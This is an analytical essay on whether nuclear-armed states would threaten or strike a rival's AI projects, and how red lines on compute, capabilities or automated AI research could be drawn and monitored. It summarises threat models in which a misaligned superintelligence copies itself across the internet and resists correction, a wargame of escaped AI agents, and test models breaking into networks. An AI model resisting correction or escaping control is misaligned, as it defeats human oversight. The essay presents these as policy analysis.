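Shared danger can restrain a state only if the state's own restraint reduces that danger. In the last version of his model, Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others, and finds that they could make cooperation possible. Tan's shared catastrophe does not, because in his model a state faces the same danger whether it waits or deploys.

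## Whether a rival's AGI would be worth a nuclear risk

With the illustrative numbers in the last section, a state gains by bombing a datacenter only if it thinks the rival's AGI would be at least four-fifths as bad as a nuclear war. Very few things are that bad. The two that might be are loss of control and domination by a rival, which are the fears behind these proposals. If the target doubts that the threatening state sees AGI this way, it will also doubt the threat.

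### Catastrophe from AI that nobody controls

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how people might lose control. Developers reward an AI system for doing what they want, but this doesn't show them why it does so, and it may behave differently once it is in use. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to copy itself across the internet and resist correction, even if it were not hostile to people. Rendall and colleagues conclude that people could stop it only before it became superintelligent. If so, a state would have to strike while the danger was still only predicted.

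If a leader believes the forecast, a strike can make sense even when it risks great losses. On the last section's figures, which count a nuclear war as a loss of 100, a strike is worthwhile whenever the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by its size exceeds 40. If human extinction would be ten times as bad as the nuclear war, because it would also destroy every other country and all future generations, the state should strike if it puts the chance of extinction above 4%.

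That result depends on ethics as well as forecasts. A government that cares only about its own citizens might think extinction hardly worse than a war that destroyed all its cities. For that government, the loss is about 100, and the chance would have to exceed 40%.

Expert opinion doesn't settle which side of these thresholds a leader should be on. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But power-seeking AI might not cause a catastrophe, and the respondents were guessing about systems that nobody had built. One president might read the survey and conclude that 4% is far too low. Another might dismiss the subject as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect most policymakers to do until they have concrete evidence.

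A government that fears losing control of superintelligence but keeps racing to build it will have trouble persuading anyone that it would risk nuclear war to stop the same work abroad. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this problem because his ban would apply to everyone.

James Fearon is wary of this way of arguing. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he writes that if we may imagine any capability that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. He means this as a warning against unlimited imagination, though Yudkowsky's actual proposal is not far from it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own, so his case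 against panic, which is about nuclear weapons and rival states, does not address that danger.

### Domination by a rival that controls its AI

If the rival does control its AI, much depends on whether the loser of the race would still have a working second strike. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that this matters more than who gets AGI first. They argue that the winner would not rule the world unless AGI could disable other states' nuclear weapons. If it could, its owner could demand tribute or annex territory, and the world would be in grave danger whoever won.

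Losing the AGI race would still be a serious setback. Goldstein and Salib expect that an AGI power could win proxy wars almost at will, because its rivals would not credibly risk their own destruction over another country's territory. They doubt, for example, that the United States could threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own soil but would lose the power to police the globe. No American government has treated that power as worth a nuclear war.

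In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways a state with AGI might defeat a rival's second strike. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a *splendid first strike*. It could cut the communications that carry the order to fire. Or it could build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

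Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint traces that human analysts miss. But the owner can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and the attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one breakthrough in detection might expose the whole fleet, or one good decoy might save several submarines. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer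 hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Mobile launchers, which carry missiles by road, look more vulnerable. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI could learn to recognise them from photographs, and the United States probably collects more satellite data than its analysts can examine. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. But the launchers' owner can respond with mostly cheap countermeasures, including netting over roads, decoy trucks, faster vehicles, and travel at night or under cloud.

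Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defense is even less likely than a splendid first strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys give the defender more objects to track. A state could also deliver its weapons without missiles. Russia, apparently worried about American defenses, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

An attack on command systems is perhaps the most plausible of the three, since weapons do no harm if the order to fire never arrives. But Fearon points out that a cyberattack would block those orders only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. A nuclear state can also keep its command systems off outside networks and rely on codes printed on paper. The only threat Fearon isn't sure anyone could counter is an AGI that could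 brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and he isn't sure nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

More generally, a splendid first strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could give a trustworthy estimate of the strike's chances of success. A president would have to rely on that estimate in deciding to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons.

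His argument also covers coercion short of war. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a contest between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, AGI would make a state much stronger but give it little extra leverage over a nuclear-armed rival.

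If Fearon is right, domination is not a large enough danger to justify bombing a nuclear power's datacenters. The strike would have to come before the AGI was ready, when the rival's nuclear weapons certainly worked, to prevent a failure of deterrence that might never happen. A government that fears domination could more safely spend money on submarines, decoys and secure communications.

The remedy takes time, though, which weakens his argument. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI improves faster than states can adapt. Rivals could see and respond to a state filling the ocean with new sensors, but they might not notice if it used better AI to analyse data it already collected. Fearon accepts that countermeasures depend on politics and organisation, which are often slow. Some countermeasures would also raise the risk of an unintended nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib mention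 two, allowing more people to order a launch and building "dead hand" systems that would fire automatically unless somebody kept cancelling the order.

Fear could also lead to war even if the weapons were safe. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon agrees that such mutual fear could make a crisis more dangerous, though he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely.

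Even an AGI that gave its owner better weapons would not produce power by itself. In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes lists five ways AGI might shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control and later political effects. Most of these would take time and require other people's cooperation. Fearon argues that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm would still need factories, trained units and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both.

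### Whether China would act on the fear

These arguments are about what AGI could do, but a state decides whether to strike on the basis of what it expects. In the IAPS paper on deterrence and superintelligence, Oscar Delaney takes the case in which the United States is ahead and breaks MAIM into three premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He thinks this is about 70% likely.
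2. China will then sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months. He puts this at about 60%.
3. The United States will then back down and not risk a world war. He puts this at about 60% too.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that threats or sabotage would stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The three probabilities are one researcher's judgments, and the result depends on their accuracy.

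The best reason to accept the first premise is that a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research. The leader could interfere with its rivals' projects, build up its industry and eventually acquire a decisive military advantage. China would also have reason to fear an American AI that escaped control, since it could disempower both countries. Delaney expects Chinese spies to keep up with technical progress, and he thinks the change would probably take months or years, which would give Beijing time to notice.

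He objects, as Fearon does, that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. Many influential people in China also doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will ever lead to superintelligence. A spy who obtains the plans for a new AI system still has to predict how the system will affect world politics.

His definition of lost power includes military defeat, the Communist Party losing control of China, and China ceasing to be a great power. Nuclear weapons offer less protection against the last two than against invasion. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they didn't save its government from economic failure and political revolt. So Delaney's first premise could be true even if Fearon is right about submarines and missiles. But the Soviet leaders didn't start a nuclear war to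 save their position, which should make us more cautious about the second premise.

Delaney supports that second premise by arguing that most governments put their own survival above everything else. The United States has sometimes overthrown governments it thought stood in its way, and China might not trust it to show restraint once it had overwhelming power. But China would have to fear retaliation, especially for a physical attack on American soil. It might also expect to steal or copy the American technology soon enough to avoid falling far behind, although a chip shortage could limit its use of a stolen model. Bombing another country's civilian AI projects is also far outside normal practice, though hacking them is not. Delaney answers that norms can change fast, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

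His 60% covers every kind of sabotage, from hacking to nuclear attack, so it is not the chance that China would bomb datacenters. He thinks the harsher measures are much less likely. A reader who finds Fearon convincing might cut the first premise from 70% to 20%, which would lower the final figure to about 7%, but that would be reasonable only if Beijing found Fearon convincing too.

Burdette and Demelash rely less on a single forecast and ask what conditions would make a preventive attack attractive. They conclude that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. One likely reason for the second is that a state with AGI would know what the technology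 could do, while a state trying to stop a rival would be acting on a prediction.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their four main variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). The variables are the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is coming anyway. The danger of an attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first state to keep its lead. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the state behind has more reason to try to catch up.

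In the worst case Burdette and Demelash describe, leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. But they add that these leaders would also have to believe they could attack without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. This last belief is the hardest to hold when the rival has nuclear weapons, though it is easier to hold about a cyberattack than about an air raid.

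Clark argues that people who work on AI policy may make war more likely if they persuade leaders that AGI will be enormously powerful. That is true if leaders hear only about its power. A leader who also came to believe that nobody could control AGI might want to stop building it at home, and could then offer the rival that halt as well as making threats.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, an attack might not eliminate the rival's program, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either one going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they do not rule it out, because leaders have accepted a risk of nuclear war before, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly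 improving themselves. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war, even if neither side had planned to bomb a datacenter, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### What officials believe

Nobody has faced this decision, so the closest thing to direct evidence comes from exercises. RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise an American president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. After the players discuss it, they learn of a new development and have to respond again.

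*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already built something that qualifies as AGI, and asks the government for help.

The players' advice followed their beliefs about the stakes. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Players' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures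 that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Slowing China down can mean many things short of a strike, including tighter controls on chips.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a second scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which an AI has escaped control. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first the players do not know who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

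If China had launched the attack, the players said, it would be an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively and try to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. They recognised that they could not easily do both. The belief that an AI is out of control provides the strongest justification for a strike, but it led these players toward working with the rival. The rival in the game was also a victim and had strong reason to help, whereas the case for a strike is strongest against a government that sees no danger and refuses to stop.

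These results are suggestive at best. The Robot Insurgency runs involved 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played American officials, so the exercises are weak evidence of how Beijing would decide. Players in a two-hour game also know that no cities are at risk. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten more exercises in the RAND series, with 119 participants, but those concerned a virus designed with AI.

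Some American politicians take the dangers seriously without accepting that there is a single decisive threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting of security experts and two Democratic representatives, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could threaten national security and global stability, but they disagreed about what "AGI" means and were unsure when it would come.

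President Trump has been much less worried about losing control of AI than about losing to China. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising problems that would never happen, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), an Irish news report. On September 26, just after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he compared fears that AI would kill everyone to "hoaxes" such as global warming. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, also quotes him as saying that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to its rival.

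His government has nevertheless agreed with China to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within a week, Trump again rejected calls to work with China on safety and announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

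Xi has spoken more about control. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said AI must always remain under human control and urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). In the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asks how people should get along with "thinking machines", but he also compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those inventions changed the balance of power over decades, and no country bombed a rival's power stations to stop it from having electricity. A leader who really thinks of AI this way would see little reason for a preventive strike. However, conference speeches are a poor guide to private beliefs, and China has an obvious interest in discouraging American restrictions justified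 by national security.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing toward superintelligence, at least in public. They warn that American talk of a race could lead China to start racing. Stokes is a little less sure, since he sees AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing.

If Trump threatened to bomb Chinese datacenters to save humanity from uncontrolled AI, Beijing could point out that he had called that danger a hoax. A threat based on the fear of Chinese domination would fit his public statements much better. But it would also invite China to fear American domination in the same way, which would give it a motive to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind an American race for superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival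 first, then China has a reason to fight before the United States builds it.

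## Drawing the red line and seeing it crossed

A state that intends to act before its rival has superintelligence must decide what would count as getting close, tell the rival where that line is, and detect when the rival crosses it. In September 1962 Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against placing offensive missiles in Cuba, and in October an American spy plane photographed launch sites while Soviet crews were still building them. Kennedy had evidence he could show the world and some days to use it. But the two governments interpreted his warning differently, because Soviet officials insisted that weapons sent to protect Cuba were defensive.

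A red line over AI has to meet the same conditions. Both sides must understand the line in the same way, and the threatening state must be able to see its rival cross it early enough to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis adds that the rival must be unable to build the forbidden system without crossing the line.

Writers have suggested drawing the red line at an amount of compute, a measured capability, or the point where AI takes over AI research.

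### An amount of compute

Yudkowsky's worldwide ban relies on a cap on the computing power used in any single training run. A large advantage of this cap is that a number of operations means the same thing in Washington and Beijing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls monitoring compute the most straightforward way to verify limits on AI. Datacenters and their power supplies are visible, and a treaty could require their owners to produce logs of how the chips were used. Chips might also certify their own use cryptographically without revealing how a company trains its models. A state can also draw the line early, because it can count chips before anyone starts the training run that worries it.

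Without a treaty, a state has no logs to inspect and must watch from outside. It can estimate how much compute its rival has, but can learn little about how the rival uses it. Satellite photographs show a datacenter's building and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Abecassis would accept this limit and draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, even though that would delay some of the benefits of AI.

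A limit on datacenters is harder to enforce by threat than a ban on one dangerous method. The target gives up little by abandoning a single method, so the threat of a modest punishment can be enough. A datacenter limit also restricts medical research and shopping sites, so the target would need to fear a much harsher punishment. The limits that outsiders can observe most easily tend to be the ones a target has most reason to refuse. The United States and China also already have many large datacenters, so a low limit would require them to close some.

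A fixed cap on compute stops working as algorithms improve. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, and that states set the cap at a tenth of what a dangerous system would need today. After about three years and four months, a developer could build that system without exceeding the cap. Yudkowsky would lower the cap over time for this reason. But to lower it by the right amount, states would have to know how good the best algorithms are, including the ones that companies keep secret.

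### A measured capability

A red line based on what an AI can do is closer to what people fear. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists three "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. Two governments could easily disagree about whether a system had any of them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests (Biddle, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, 2026). A nervous rival might count those break-ins as highly sophisticated cyberattacks, even though the companies could describe them as tests that went wrong.

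Standard tests are least precise for the strongest models, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a red line defined by a test score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a software task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes about half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's newest model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A red line at 40 hours, a normal working week, would have fallen inside that interval, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed it. The tests had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart.

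Cotra, who works at METR, also predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Less than two months later, she thought that was much too conservative. If a specialist can misjudge a public model by this much, a foreign ministry will struggle to predict when a secret one will reach the red line.

Abecassis points out that developers themselves often cannot predict what their next model will do. Progress also tends to be general, so a company that only wants a better programming assistant will probably get a better AI researcher too. A model's abilities can also grow a good deal after its main training run, as developers refine it or give it tools. It might pass an inspection in March and cross the line in June without anyone training a new model. A foreign government faces all these problems and usually cannot test the model.

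### AI that automates AI research

MAIM's proposers draw their red line at the "intelligence recursion" described earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja reserve the term for fully autonomous research, not today's AI-assisted kind. They think it is the most plausible route to dominance and a plausible route to loss of control, so the line targets the actual danger. It also permits nearly everything else people do with AI.

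Abecassis objects that this red line is at about the last point where a state could still react. Once a developer has AI that can write software on its own, it may need only a short time to turn that AI into something decisive, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. He compares this time to the "breakout" time of a nuclear program, the interval between having permitted technology and having a bomb. If the interval is short, the rival needs very accurate monitoring and a very fast response, and he doubts it could have either.

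Abecassis also argues that the MAIM proposal is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections, so that it need not rely on spies. But if the threat applies only when the rival crosses a line, and the state needs inspections to detect the crossing, then it needs the inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to secure them. Abecassis sees one way out, which is for the state to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI until the rival allows inspections. He calls this blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

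Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. If that proves too optimistic, they say, the inspections that MAIM recommends could support earlier lines with wider margins. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. The American warning of a nuclear response to a very destructive cyberattack, for example, does not specify how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Courts similarly enforce duties to behave "reasonably" without defining the word in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful. For the rest, they propose that governments talk continually about what they will tolerate and use early, limited sabotage as a warning.

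The power grid example is weaker than it looks. If an enemy blacked out half of the United States, everybody would know, and only the American response would be uncertain. With a recursion, the rival may be unsure whether anything has happened. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because a court can compel a company to hand over its records, hear both sides and then decide what was reasonable, but no court can do this for the United States and China.

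Supporters of deterrence have a better answer to the circularity problem than they recognize. A state does not need proof that a rival has crossed the line to make a demand. It can announce that it will treat secrecy itself as the offence and act on suspicion unless the rival shows otherwise. This policy is coherent and gives the rival a reason to open up, but it is also how the United States treated Iraq in 2002.

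### Progress in small steps

Strategists call the tactic of advancing by small steps *salami slicing*. Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a child must have invented it. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parent never finds the moment to enforce the rule. Abecassis expects this tactic to defeat a red line drawn at automated research, because the help AI gives researchers grows smoothly.

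In the earlier payoff example, a strike removed 30% of the danger and caused harm of 12. Suppose a rival's project advances in ten steps, each adding 5 to the loss its neighbour expects. A strike would prevent only 1.5 of the harm added by any single step, so nobody would start a war over one. For a government that adds up the steps, striking becomes worthwhile at the ninth, when it would prevent harm of 13.5. But by then the government has let eight steps pass, so the rival may expect it to let the ninth pass too, and it has to explain to its allies, its public and the rival why this step is different.

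This can happen without bad faith. At Google DeepMind in October 2026, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That share might fall to 60%, then 30%, then 5%, as engineers hand over the work AI has learned to do. "Fully autonomous" suggests that a recursion begins only when the share reaches zero, so a company could stay within the line indefinitely by keeping one engineer to approve the AI's work. If the line is set at 30%, somebody has to explain why 31% is safe and count the code changes inside a foreign company.

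### What outsiders could see in late 2026

Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation also has to be a plausible cause, since extra compute could produce the same speed-up. This threshold is far short of full automation, but it is a fairly generous test of whether anyone can see such a line crossed, because it is numerical and was chosen in advance by the people with the best access to the data.

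In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

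METR then spent 11 weeks investigating. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers studied internal data on unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies.

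The public could check very little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

Informed people also disagreed about when Anthropic crossed its line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought it had already met it. On November 10, the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It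 based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and credited an unusually strong new model to more compute and organisational investment. But on November 29 The News International published *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements may be compatible if he used the term loosely. Still, if China had by then threatened to sabotage any American project that used recursive self-improvement, he would have appeared to admit in an interview that Google DeepMind was using it.

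English speakers already disagreed about what "recursive self-improvement" meant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without people, and said "we are not there yet". Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, used it for any AI that speeds up the training of later AI, and judged that the world was in the early to middle stages of it. A translator working for a foreign ministry would have had to choose between these definitions.

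A Chinese analyst writing in late November about whether American companies were automating AI research would not have had enough evidence from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when internal models are included. He also notes that METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration.

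Spies could have improved on this, though perhaps not by much. The analyst would have learned from a copy of the private August report that the speed-up was close to two and that Anthropic was unsure whether it was above or below two. An engineer recruited as a source might have been less useful. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about the risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The analyst would have had the same problems interpreting stolen test results that METR had, without 15 cooperative employees to explain them.

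A careful analyst could still have concluded that at least one American company was speeding up, that AI was probably responsible for much of the speed-up, and that people were still directing the research. That would justify more spying or a request for talks. But the Chinese leadership could not have known from it whether Anthropic had crossed a red line set at a twofold speed-up, and they would have been foolish to bomb anything based on it.

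An American analyst studying a Chinese company would probably have had even less information. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, but an analyst can't tell from a finished model how much of the development work AI did.

Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that all this happened well short of their line, and that full automation would leave larger traces. A company might move most of its chips from customers to its own research, and its models might improve at a startling rate. The more serious worry is that governments would have too little time to respond. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, even with the company's help. If a recursion took six months, an assessment of that length would take up more than two-fifths of it before any government began to debate what to do. Cotra warns that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence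 within a year.

### False alarms

A state watching its red line can wrongly conclude that the line has been crossed, or miss a real crossing. Reducing one error usually increases the other, unless the state finds better evidence.

Suppose a government receives 200 suspicious reports about foreign AI projects over several years, and 10 of them are about projects that have really crossed its red line. Its analysts recognise 9 of the 10 but also raise the alarm over 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so only 9 of their 28 alarms, or about a third, are real. If they insist on stronger evidence, they might recognise 6 of the 10 and raise only 4 false alarms. In that case 6 of their 10 alarms are real, but they miss four dangerous projects rather than one.

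Under the earlier payoff figures, when the feared loss is as bad as a nuclear war, a strike is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above 40%. The government should therefore never strike on the first kind of alarm alone. It could gain by striking on the second kind, but only if a project that had crossed the line was more than two-thirds likely to cause the loss.

Iraq shows how a government can convince itself despite such doubts. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The nuclear finding was based partly on a shipment of aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges that enrich uranium, but the Energy Department's specialists thought they were for ordinary rockets. Reports of mobile germ-weapon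 laboratories came largely from an Iraqi defector in Germany, who later admitted inventing them. After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear program.

The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the 1991 Gulf War, when they badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear work. Inspectors found a much larger program after the war. Analysts who remembered this had reason to suspect that Iraq was hiding something again.

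Evidence about a datacenter will often be more ambiguous than the evidence about Iraq was, because an AI chip has thousands of likely uses, while Iraq's aluminium tubes had perhaps two.

AI can produce false alarms too. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. This account comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on anonymous sources. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst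 then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard report, which made it look like any other intelligence.

Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying evidence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". Biddle argues that it could have led to human extinction. That seems overstated, since boarding a cargo ship is several steps away from a nuclear exchange, and the officials caught the error in time.

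They caught the mistake by going back to the intelligence behind the report. They could also have found it by boarding the ship and opening the containers. Somebody who doubts a report about a Chinese training run can't settle the matter with that kind of inspection. The evidence may be intercepted messages, power readings and stolen test scores, with more material than people can read, so analysts will be tempted to have an AI read it. A government that fears a fast recursion will also feel that it has less time to check.

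### Missed crossings

A state that learns from Iraq and waits for firm proof may wait too long, most likely because its rival has found a better algorithm, which does not show up on a satellite photograph. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by what one forecaster counted as more than eight months of progress in two, the company credited human researchers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that it had interviewed the people involved. The company also admitted that it could not publish its most direct evidence because the details were too sensitive. A larger training run may also have contributed, but outsiders had no reliable figure for that either, and a rival counting chips could have missed both the researchers' advances and the larger run.

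Developers can also hide a project or spread it out. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is difficult for now, because the largest datacenters give off too much heat to put underground easily, and hardening them would take time the developer needs for the race. Their argument is reasonable for a single enormous site, but less reassuring for a company that divides its work among a dozen ordinary datacenters or rents chips in other countries. Daley notes that any real monitoring system would need cooperation from the states that host such chips and cloud services. Automated research may be easier to spread out than a big training run, since many AIs can work on separate problems and exchange results, although they would still need chips for their experiments.

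Hiding a project well from spies can make a false alarm more likely, which is a problem for a developer that wants to keep its rivals calm. A rival that knows it could miss the crossing of a red line may lower its standard of evidence, or decide to strike at an earlier stage, when it can still see what it is hitting.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

Iraq tried to satisfy its accusers. In December 2002 it gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages. It also let inspectors return, and by March 2003 they had found no active weapons program. The American government treated the gaps in the declaration as evidence of concealment. Iraq could not fill them, partly because it had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and kept poor records. An innocent state can open every building that inspectors ask to see and still be suspected of hiding weapons in another.

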